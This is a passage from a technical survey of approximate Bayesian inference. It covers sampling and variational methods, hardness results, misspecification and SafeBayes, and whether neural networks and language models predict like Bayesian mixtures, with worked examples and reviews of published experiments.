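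Averaging over every available statement would take too long, so the agent first selects those that best predict rewards. Ordinary selection methods tend to discard statements that predict rare rewards, so Yang-Zhao and colleagues adjust the selection to keep them. The selection is still a heuristic, and the exact mixture cannot recover a statement that was wrongly discarded. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) calls Φ-AIXI-CTW the best approximation of AIXI at the time, but criticises it for fixing its statements at the start. The paper extends the agent to take in new statements as it runs. The agent still cannot learn a pattern until someone supplies a statement that captures it.

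## Sampling and simplified posteriors: inference in Bayesian networks

Context trees allow exact averaging because the sum over all trees splits into small sums at the nodes. For most problems with many interacting unknowns, nobody knows a similar shortcut, so people approximate the posterior. Bayesian networks are the standard setting for studying the drawbacks of doing so.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, which is then called its parent. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a full set of values is the product of the matching entries:

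$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid\text{parents of }X_i)$$

For 100 yes/no variables with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 800 numbers. Listing every combination would take about 10³⁰.

Suppose a car's battery is flat on 10% of mornings and its tank is empty on 5%, independently. The car never starts if it has either fault, and it fails to start on 2% of mornings when it has neither. One morning it doesn't start.

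| Battery | Tank | Prior × chance of not starting | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Has fuel | 0.095 × 1 | 58.6% |
| Good | Empty | 0.045 × 1 | 27.8% |
| Flat | Empty | 0.005 × 1 | 3.1% |
| Good | Has fuel | 0.855 × 0.02 | 10.5% |

The probability that the battery is flat is 61.7%. If the driver then finds the tank empty, that explains the failure, and the probability of a flat battery drops back to 10%. The two faults were independent before the failure was observed, but observing it made them dependent, and approximations often lose this kind of dependence.

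### Why a rough answer can be as hard as an exact one

The driver's table has four rows, but with $n$ unobserved yes/no variables it would have $2^n$. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that a method fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the idea using satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any values of some yes/no variables make a given logical formula true. One can build a network with a fair coin for each variable and further nodes that compute whether the formula is true. The probability that it is true equals the fraction of combinations that satisfy it, so anyone who can calculate this probability can solve the satisfiability problem. A fast method for satisfiability would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Computer scientists call problems at least as hard as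 satisfiability NP-hard.

Approximate answers are sometimes easier to compute. Tossing all the coins 10,000 times and counting how often the formula is true estimates its probability to within about 0.01. But inference usually involves evidence, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that with evidence even approximation is NP-hard.

A method that could estimate any posterior probability with an error below one half could also be used to find out whether a formula has a solution. The evidence is that the formula is true, and the method estimates the probability that the first variable is 1. If the formula has a solution, an estimate of at least one half means the true probability is above zero, so some solution sets the first variable to 1. A lower estimate means the true probability is below 1, so some solution sets it to 0. The variable is fixed at that value, and the process is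 repeated for the next one. For a formula with 100 variables, 100 estimates give a complete set of values, and checking whether they satisfy the formula shows whether it has a solution.

Always answering "one half" has an error of at most one half, and no fast method is likely to improve on that guess for every network. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* gives the same result for estimates within a constant factor of the truth. Huggins adds that, under an assumption most specialists accept, the result also holds for random methods that are only probably right.

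It is also hard to know in advance how long to sample. The rarer an event is, the more samples it takes to estimate its probability to within a given percentage. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the number of samples required by a standard sampling theorem is finite.

### Restricting the problem

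These theorems concern the worst case, and the networks that people care about may be much easier. In a chain of 100 yes/no variables, where each depends only on the one before, an algorithm can sum out the variables one at a time, and each sum involves only four combinations. Tree width is roughly the number of variables that such a calculation has to consider together at its hardest step. For 1,000 yes/no variables, exact inference takes about 2 million steps if the tree width is 10, and about 2 × 10²¹ if it is 60.

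Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, used these results against a common argument in cognitive science. Many researchers model perception and language as Bayesian inference. When critics objected that the calculations are intractable, the modellers replied that brains only approximate them. Kwisthout and colleagues answered that the approximations are generally intractable too. Their example is the most probable explanation, which is the most probable combination of values for all the hypotheses given the evidence. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

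Kwisthout and colleagues thought the modellers' sampling programs ran quickly and gave good answers because they had been run on problems that happened to be easy. They asked modellers to identify the restriction that makes those problems easy, such as low treewidth, and to argue that the problems people actually face satisfy it.

The argument is sound. A restriction also has an advantage over a good test record, because anyone can compute an upper bound on a network's treewidth before running it, and so find out how long exact inference could take.

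Approximation may still be useful under restrictions that don't help exact methods. Kwisthout (2015) was unsure whether approximating the most probable values of some variables becomes tractable under different conditions from finding them exactly. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout (2016) looked for such conditions for sampling.

Huggins describes Dagum and Luby's 1997 sampling algorithm for estimating posterior probabilities. It is fast as long as no probability in the tables changes by too large a factor when the parents' values change. In the car example, the chance of starting falls from 98% to zero, so the condition fails. If a faulty car still started 1% of the time, the factor would be 98. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle, because tables with near-certain entries can encode logic puzzles.

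*A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) presents an earlier algorithm that calculates a limit on its running time in advance from the network's structure and probability tables. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that several relaxations in the research literature don't make inference efficient.

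### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain sampling moves at random through the possible combinations of values, in such a way that it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest form is Gibbs sampling. For the car that won't start, it works as follows:

1. Start with any combination that fits the evidence, such as a flat battery and a tank with fuel.
2. Draw a new value for the battery, given the current value for the tank. The battery is flat with a probability of 10% if the tank is empty and 84.7% if it has fuel.
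3. Draw a new value for the tank, given the battery. The tank is empty with a probability of 5% if the battery is flat and 72.5% if it is good.
4. Record the combination and return to step 2.

As the run gets longer, the share of records with a flat battery approaches 61.7%, the exact answer. No step requires adding up the whole table, because each draw compares only the values of one variable.

If the chain can reach every combination from every other, the recorded shares converge on the posterior from any starting point. But convergence can take an extremely long time. Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they differ only one time in a million. If both start at 0, each draw sets one variable equal to the other with a probability of 99.9999%. After 10,000 draws, there is a 99% chance that the chain has never left the starting combination. In that case the recorded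 shares look stable, but they put the probability that the first variable is 1 at zero, when it is actually one half.

Running several chains from different starting points would expose this problem if at least one chain started at 1. Disagreement between chains shows that they haven't converged, but chains that agree may all have missed the same region.

Strong links between variables also slow the chain in less extreme cases. For example, suppose the posterior of two quantities is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with means of zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If one quantity is fixed, the other has a variance of only 0.19, so Gibbs sampling moves in small steps. It needs nearly ten rounds to estimate a mean as well as one independent sample would, and about a thousand if the correlation is 0.999. Deciding how many samples are worth the computing time is a problem for the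 theory of metareasoning.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. The user chooses the family, and a computer adjusts a distribution $q$ from it until no small change brings it closer. This is possible even though nobody can calculate the posterior itself, because

$$\log P(D)=E_q\big[\log P(D,h)-\log q(h)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)\big)$$

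Here $E_q$ is the average over hypotheses $h$ drawn from $q$. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior and is zero only if they match. The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the first term on the right lowers the divergence by the same amount. A computer can calculate the first term, but usually not $\log P(D)$, so the user doesn't know how large the remaining divergence is.

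A common choice is the factorised family, in which all the unknowns are independent. For the two correlated quantities, the best factorised distribution keeps both means but gives each quantity a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is its variance when the other is fixed. The variance is this small because the divergence heavily penalises $q$ for putting weight where the posterior has almost none, as a wider distribution without the correlation would.

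| | Exact posterior | Factorised approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each quantity | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each quantity | 1 | 0.19 |
| True coverage of its 95% interval | 95% | 61% |
| Chance that a quantity exceeds 2 | 1 in 44 | about 1 in 450,000 |
| Variance of the sum | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2 | 0.38 |

The approximation understates the variance of the sum and overstates the variance of the difference, so multiplying all its variances by one correction factor can't fix both errors. Its errors are worst for rare events, which matter most when a mistake would be very harmful.

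Outside normal distributions, even the means can be wrong. For the car, the best factorised distribution gives a 78% chance of a flat battery and an 11% chance of an empty tank, while the true figures are 62% and 31%. The battery is still the more likely fault under the approximation, so a driver who used it to decide what to check first would choose correctly.

Rankings of combinations are less reliable. In the correlated example, the values (1, 1) have about seven times the probability density of (0.5, −0.5). The factorised approximation reverses the order, giving (0.5, −0.5) about 50 times the density of (1, 1). The approximation may therefore leave a decision that depends on one quantity unchanged but alter a decision that depends on both.

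The probabilities computed from one set of samples or one fitted distribution are coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. But they can still be wrong after new evidence. If the driver finds the tank empty and uses the factorised distribution without refitting it, the chance of a flat battery stays at 78% instead of dropping to 10%.

### Checking an approximate posterior

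Simulation can test calibration even when the exact posterior is intractable. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the approximate method and records whether its 95% interval contains the true value. Over many repetitions, a calibrated method's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, whereas those of the factorised approximation above would contain it about 61% of the time.

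Xing, Nicholls and Lee (2019), in *Calibrated Approximate Bayesian Inference*, develop a way to estimate this coverage when people can simulate the ideal model but can't calculate with it. They note that an earlier procedure worked on simple problems but didn't scale to larger ones.

An average over simulated cases can hide a bad failure in a rare case, as in Li and Teng's construction for predictors. The simulated data also come from the model itself, so an exact posterior always passes this test, even if the real process is nothing like any hypothesis in the class.

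### When exact updating favours bad hypotheses

Dominance limits the mixture's log loss even under misspecification, but the posterior may fail to settle on the best hypothesis in the class, contrary to what many people expected. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports this failure in ordinary linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs.

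In the main experiment, only four of 50 possible inputs affected the output. Half the data points followed this rule with some noise, and in the other half the inputs and the output were exactly zero. The hypothesis class contained the correct rule, but every hypothesis in it wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point. The zero points lay exactly on the correct line, so one might expect them to help.

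The posterior favoured complicated hypotheses that used many irrelevant inputs. In the longer report that preceded the paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) reported a squared error of about three times the best achievable until there were about 100 data points. The posterior was also overconfident about its own accuracy. It recovered slowly with much more data, and recovery took even longer with 100 possible inputs. When the noise assumption was correct, Bayesian updating did very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

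The complicated hypotheses nearly agree when the inputs are all zero but disagree widely elsewhere, so their average is precise at those easy points and vague at the others. This matches the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis can, so the mixture has lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class, even though its members predict badly. If the model and prior had been right, a lead as large as the mixture's after about 90 points would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion. The log-loss guarantee held throughout, but it doesn't extend to squared error when the mixture resembles none of its members.

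Grünwald and van Ommen used exact formulas for the posterior, so more computing would not have helped. Enlarging the hypothesis class made matters worse because the added hypotheses shared the same false assumption.

A simpler example in the 2014 report shows how exact updating can create false confidence. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses in the class are that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. These are equally wrong. In 100 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 occurs more than a third of the time, and it gives odds of at least a million to one for one wrong hypothesis over the other.

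### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight, by raising each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the reasoner learns nothing when η = 0. In the earlier example of a machine that prints 1111, setting η to one half makes the four digits count as two, so the posterior probability of "always 1" falls from 97% to 89%.

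Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each of several values of η, it goes through the data in order and averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses at each point, weighted by the posterior from the earlier data. It picks the η with the lowest total. Scoring the hypotheses individually matters because the log loss of their combined prediction would reward the same misleading averaging. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose η by a standard Bayesian method, the predictions were still poor.

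In the main experiment, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was right and far better when it was wrong. When the assumption was wrong, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they don't prove that the posterior would fail forever with infinitely many possible inputs. The effect is smaller but still present when the easy points are only close to zero. They cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary updating on several real data sets, but they acknowledge in their supplementary material that some problems of misspecification remain even with a lower learning rate.

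Slower learning also makes the predictions less coherent. In the 1111 example with η at one half, the mixture gives two 1s in a row a probability of 75% before any digits appear. Multiplying the probability of the first 1 by the probability of the second after updating on the first gives 72.4%. Under Bayes' rule the two figures would be equal, and the proof that log losses add up over a sequence relies on that equality.

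## Neural networks trained to predict as approximate Bayesian reasoners

Markov chain sampling and variational inference start again for each new set of data. Amortised inference does most of the computing in advance. Researchers generate many practice problems from a prior, train a neural network to predict the answers, and then use the network on real data. Statisticians call it amortised because one round of training serves all the later uses. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, learn from human text in much the same way, so the theory may apply to them too.

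A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple calculations, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to lower the network's average log loss on examples. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed.

### From log loss to the Bayesian mixture

Suppose someone trains a network on three million sequences of digits. Two million come from machines that always print 1 and one million from fair coins, which matches the Occam weights of these two hypotheses in the example of the four 1s. All of the machine sequences begin with 1111, and so do about 62,500 of the coin sequences. The next digit is 1 in all of these machine sequences and half of these coin sequences, which is 98.5% of the total. A predictor therefore gets the lowest average log loss by giving 1 a probability of 98.5% after 1111. This is also the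 Bayesian mixture's prediction, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

The general argument is short. Let each training task $\nu$ come up with probability $w_\nu$, so that the training sequences as a whole follow the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\nu$. The average log loss of any predictor $\rho$ is then

$$E_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=E_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\xi(x)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

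The first term on the right is the loss of the mixture, which doesn't depend on $\rho$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ agree, so only the Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest possible average loss. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, trace this argument to Ortega and colleagues (2019). Their paper mostly reviews their own research at Google DeepMind.

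The argument is also a possible explanation for in-context learning, an LLM's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. On this account, the prompt is the data, and the LLM's predictions change as if it were updating a posterior over the tasks in its training text.

The prior is the mix of training tasks, so it is an Occam prior only if simpler tasks are more common in the training data.

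### Capacity, training and familiar tasks

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the right parameters, and that the test tasks come from the same prior as the training tasks.

A network that is too small can't represent the mixture. If the hypotheses are programs that run for up to 1,000 steps, a network that simulated them step by step would need about 1,000 layers, unless it used shortcuts.

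Training can also fail to find good parameters when they exist. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random start.

Li and Teng analyse another problem, caused by limited training data. A network may give zero probability to an event that never occurred in training, and its log loss is infinite if the event then happens. The excess log loss, averaged over possible training sets, can therefore be infinite however many sequences each set contains. But the part of the squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows.

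If the test tasks come from a different prior, the error depends on how rare they were in training. Suppose a network's average log loss over a whole sequence is within 0.01 bits of the mixture's, and one family of tasks supplied a thousandth of the training sequences. Li and Teng's bound then limits the extra squared error on that family to about 28. That is as much as the network would incur by guessing 50/50 on some 55 digits that an ideal predictor gets right. If the trainers raise the family's share to a tenth and reach the same overall accuracy, the limit falls to about 3. (Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and then checked them.)

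A trainer who generates data from known hypotheses can sometimes calculate the mixture's loss and compare the network's loss with it. Nobody knows the corresponding loss for human text, so we can't tell from an LLM's log loss how far the model is from the ideal.

### Training on random programs

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, but it is easy to sample by feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording its output. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used this method to train neural networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. These limits make the prior computable, and it approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise.

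Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting programs 137 times as common by choosing instructions less uniformly. They also proved that almost any such change gives the Solomonoff prior of some other universal computer. Changing the computer raises the ideal predictor's total loss by at most a constant. The increase can be much larger for an approximation, because Li and Teng's bound multiplies the network's shortfall by as much as $4^c$ if description lengths on the two computers differ by up to $c$ bits. A 10-bit difference allows a factor of about a million.

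Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five network designs in three sizes and trained each network on 64 million sequences. The most important designs were transformers and LSTMs. Transformers, the design behind most LLMs, relate each symbol to all the earlier ones. LSTMs, an older design, read one symbol at a time and keep a summary of what came before. The researchers also trained networks on two other kinds of data, sequences from random context trees and a set of 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string.

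The results were clearest for context trees, because context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture for them. On sequences of 256 digits, the length used in training, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched its total loss, and the transformer's predictions on a sample sequence were nearly identical to the exact ones. But on sequences of 1,024 digits, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, while context-tree weighting works at any length.

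The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests. Every network's loss was also below an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated this bound from one shortened program per sequence. Solomonoff's predictor also counts every other program with the same output, so its loss would be below the bound too, and the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictor. Transformers trained on random programs were only slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks than a random guesser. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their networks share Solomonoff induction's universality.

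Human text is another source of varied patterns. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers compressed images and audio using the predictions of Chinchilla 70B, an LLM trained only on text. This reduced images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the LLM, which is far larger than the files. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that small transformers compress the kinds of data they were trained on well but generally transfer poorly to other kinds.

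*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a network weights programs as Solomonoff's prior does. This is correct and consistent with the log-loss argument. A network trained on human text approximates a mixture over the processes that produce that text, weighted by how much of it each produces.

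### Prior-fitted networks

Statisticians can also choose the training tasks to represent a prior they believe in. Müller and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name of prior-data fitted networks. *α-PFN* (2026) describes the procedure, which amounts to the following:

1. Draw a random process from the prior and use it to generate a table of inputs and outputs.
2. Hide the outputs in some of the rows.
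3. Give the table to a transformer and train it to predict the hidden outputs, with log loss as the penalty.
4. Repeat with new tables until the predictions stop improving.

The user then gives the network a real table with some outputs missing, and the network fills them in without further training.

The best-known example is TabPFN, which approximates the Bayesian mixture over all the processes in its prior. That prior consists mainly of random systems of causes and effects, and *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. The first version, from 2022, handled only small tables. Hollmann and colleagues published a second version in *Nature* in 2025, and later versions have followed. The technical report on TabPFN-2.5, cited in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026), claims a win rate of 87% on tables of up to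 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

A high win rate shows that the predictions are accurate, which is what most users want, but not that they are close to the mixture's predictions. A network could match its mixture perfectly and still predict badly because the prior doesn't suit the table. It would then have the same problems as exact updating under misspecification. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its training prior matches the task. It also cites Nagler's 2023 result that the symmetries of the network's design don't by themselves guarantee convergence on the right answer when the tasks change.

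### A test for Bayesian updating in language models

TabPFN's developers wrote its prior, but nobody can write down the prior of an LLM, so researchers can't compute the mixture the LLM is supposed to match. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) instead tested for a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses or patients in a trial.

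The martingale property requires that data generated from a predictor's own forecasts leave its forecast unchanged on average. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator has this property. After four 1s, it gives the next digit a 90% chance of being a 1. Suppose it generates that digit itself. It has a 90% chance of generating a 1, which raises its forecast for the following digit to 91.7%, and a 10% chance of generating a 0, which lowers the forecast to 75%. The average weighted by these probabilities is still 90%, because the generated digit contains no new information about the coin.

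Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks an LLM to simulate the rest. If the LLM lacks the martingale property, its forecast for a patient may depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last.

Researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models data from known sources, had them continue the data, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model.

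| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the expected range, GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | Violations more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

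Falck and colleagues also estimated how uncertain the models were about a coin's bias. With more data, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in LLMs is not Bayesian.

The violations are real, but they have several possible explanations. Small errors build up when a model continues its own output. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each step, the chance that it has strayed at least once is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. To limit this, Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and removed outliers. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further to follow instructions, which the log-loss derivation doesn't cover. The largest GPT-3 model, which hadn't been trained this way, did better on coin tosses.

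The test also assumes that an ideal Bayesian would regard the order of the digits as irrelevant. A Bayesian whose prior came from the internet might not, because many lists of digits that people write have trends or repeating patterns. Its predictions could obey every law of probability and still lack the martingale property. But the drug company needs a model that treats its patients as interchangeable, so the violations matter whatever their cause.

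Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a network with the lowest possible loss, which real networks don't reach. This is correct, but unless someone measures how far a network's loss is above that minimum, anyone could use the reply to excuse any deviation from Bayesian behaviour.

### Measuring the shortfall

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and calculate how much log loss they add. Suppose the Bayesian probability of an event is 70%, and an LLM gives it 60% if it reads the evidence in one order and 80% in the other. Its average excess loss is about 0.036 bits per prediction. Running the LLM on both orders and averaging the two answers would give 70% and eliminate the excess.

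In general, let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the LLM's prediction for order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average prediction over all orders. Then

$$E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

where $J$ is the cost of relying on a single order and is never negative. An LLM can therefore fail the exact test of order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. But low log loss doesn't make the dependence on order harmless. A doctor who treats patients when the probability of a disease exceeds 75% would treat the patient in this example under one order and not the other.

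Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of LLMs from 2024, on random sequences, using a Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator as the Bayesian standard. They mixed each prediction with 1% of a uniform guess to rule out zero probabilities. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter version had an excess loss of 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. The 14-billion-parameter version had about half that excess loss.

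By that point, though, predicting the observed frequencies gives nearly the same answer as Bayesian updating. The methods differ more when data are scarce. After four symbols in the four-symbol task, the smaller model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, largely because frequencies give no probability to a symbol that hasn't yet appeared. The Bayesian predictions were not consistently a better match than those of Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count. Laplace's rule is itself a Bayesian mixture with a slightly different prior, so this isn't evidence against Bayesian behaviour. But the experiment can't distinguish Bayesian updating from any other rule that leaves a sensible amount of probability for unseen symbols.

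The excess was larger in harder tasks. When the LLM continued number pairs that followed a noisy straight line, its excess was 0.13 bits per digit after 100 pairs, compared with 0.32 when there were two inputs instead of one. Chlon and colleagues also gave two LLMs factual questions with passages of evidence in varying order. Averaging over orders reduced prediction loss by 0.15 bits per token (a word or part of a word) for the smaller Qwen model but by only 0.014 for Llama 3.1. The extra loss from depending on order can thus differ tenfold between models of similar size.

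The dependence on order comes from positional encoding, the signals that mark each symbol's place in a transformer's input. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without these signals. Apart from rounding error, the order of the tosses mattered only with the signals, and even then the worst order tried added at most about 2 bits of loss over 200 tosses. Removing the signals is not a remedy for a language model, because it needs information about word order. When Chlon and colleagues disrupted the signals in a task where the first example mattered, the loss rose more than fivefold.

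### Posteriors in purpose-built transformers

Transformers trained for one statistical problem have come closer to the Bayesian ideal than general LLMs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to produce posteriors over hidden quantities as well as predictions. The transformers often matched the posteriors sampled by long Markov chain runs, and often stayed close to them when the test data differed from the training data. They sometimes did better than older approximate methods.

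*Universal priors* (2026) studies problems in which a statistician estimates many related quantities at once and uses all the data to learn which values are typical. A trained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer on problems where that answer was easy to compute. On samples longer than those in training, it behaved like a Bayesian with a reduced learning rate, which gives the data less weight, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for misspecification. The rate was roughly the training length divided by the test length, so the transformer learned about as much from a longer sample as from one of the training length.

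This is a fairly benign way to fail, since the network is less certain than it could be. But Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed badly when the sequences became four times as long. Which failure occurs depends on the network's design, so Bayesian theory doesn't predict it. Genewein and colleagues suspect that positional encoding caused the bad failure.

### Bayesian predictions without Bayesian parts

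Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the claim that neural networks predict like a Bayesian on average, which is different from the claim that they are built of Bayesian parts. In 2005 Wilson wanted an AI that was Bayesian from the ground up, so that its designers could prove things about it. A neural network's parts multiply, add and apply simple functions, and any resemblance to Bayes' rule appears only in the behaviour of the whole. The network stores no list of hypotheses and their weights that an inspector could read.

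Researchers have nevertheless found, inside trained networks, some of the quantities that a Bayesian would need. Genewein and colleagues describe work by Mikulik and colleagues, who trained LSTMs on coin tosses and matched the networks' internal states to the running counts of heads and tails that an exact Bayesian keeps.

Chlon and colleagues found similar counts in Qwen2.5 and tested whether the model uses them. They ran it on two prompts with different counts and copied the part of the internal state that carried the counts from the first run into the second. This moved the second prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the first, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The counts therefore influence the predictions, but a model that only predicted the observed frequencies would also need them, so finding them doesn't show that the model applies Bayes' rule.

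Coin tosses are an easy case, because two counts summarise all the data. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses tasks with very large numbers of hypotheses whose posteriors can still be computed exactly, and compares several network designs to find the internal operations that make inference possible. Nobody can check an LLM's answers to ordinary questions in the same way, because there is no exact posterior to compare them with.

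### Simplicity before training

Some researchers argue that neural networks have an Occam prior before they see any data, separate from the prior they learn from their training tasks. The Occam prior arises because many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others.

The smallest example is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a parameter, adds a third parameter and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If one draws the three parameters at random from a standard normal distribution, the two simplest functions, "always 0" and "always 1", together come up 55% of the time. They would come up 12.5% of the time if all 16 functions were equally likely.

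*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard and colleagues, argues that larger networks with random parameters compute very simple functions far more often than chance would suggest. Researchers in this area often study functions with several yes/no inputs. With seven inputs, a function is a list of 128 binary digits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. A common measure of a function's simplicity is how much a standard compression program can shorten its list.

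A bias toward simple functions could help explain the old puzzle of why networks with far more parameters than they need can still predict new data well. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data. This would contradict Occam's razor if simplicity meant having few parameters, but not if large networks mostly compute simple functions.

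The inference from random networks to trained ones is less secure. If training drew random parameters until a network fitted the data, the trained network would be a sample from the built-in prior updated by Bayes' rule. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that holds even for data unlike the training data. Real training instead adjusts one set of parameters step by step, and Shaw et al.'s experiment shows that it can miss a simple solution even when the objective favours that solution.

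Compressibility is also a limited measure of simplicity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* criticises the use of compressibility as evidence for a prior like Solomonoff's, because a standard compression program detects only statistical regularities. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a standard compressor can't shorten them.

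The built-in prior also depends on details unrelated to the problem. If the neuron's inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the two constant functions' share of the prior falls from 55% to 22%. With either coding, the neuron cannot compute "exactly one input is on", although that function takes only a few words to describe. The prior assigns it zero weight, so dominance gives no guarantee if that function is the true one.

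## Beliefs about calculations not yet finished: logical induction

Samplers and neural networks approximate the answers of an exact Bayesian reasoner, which already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. Solomonoff induction assumes it too, because it weighs each program by what it prints, as if running the program required no computation.

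The definition of π determines whether its digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, but the known ways of finding out would take more steps than any computer will ever run. Suppose someone offers a machine a 5-cent ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. About one in ten of the known digits is a 7, so the ticket seems worth about 10 cents. A machine that buys it for this reason is treating a 7 as about 10% likely.

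A machine that assigns a 10% probability to a digit it hasn't yet computed being a 7 violates the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. The machine must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be zero.

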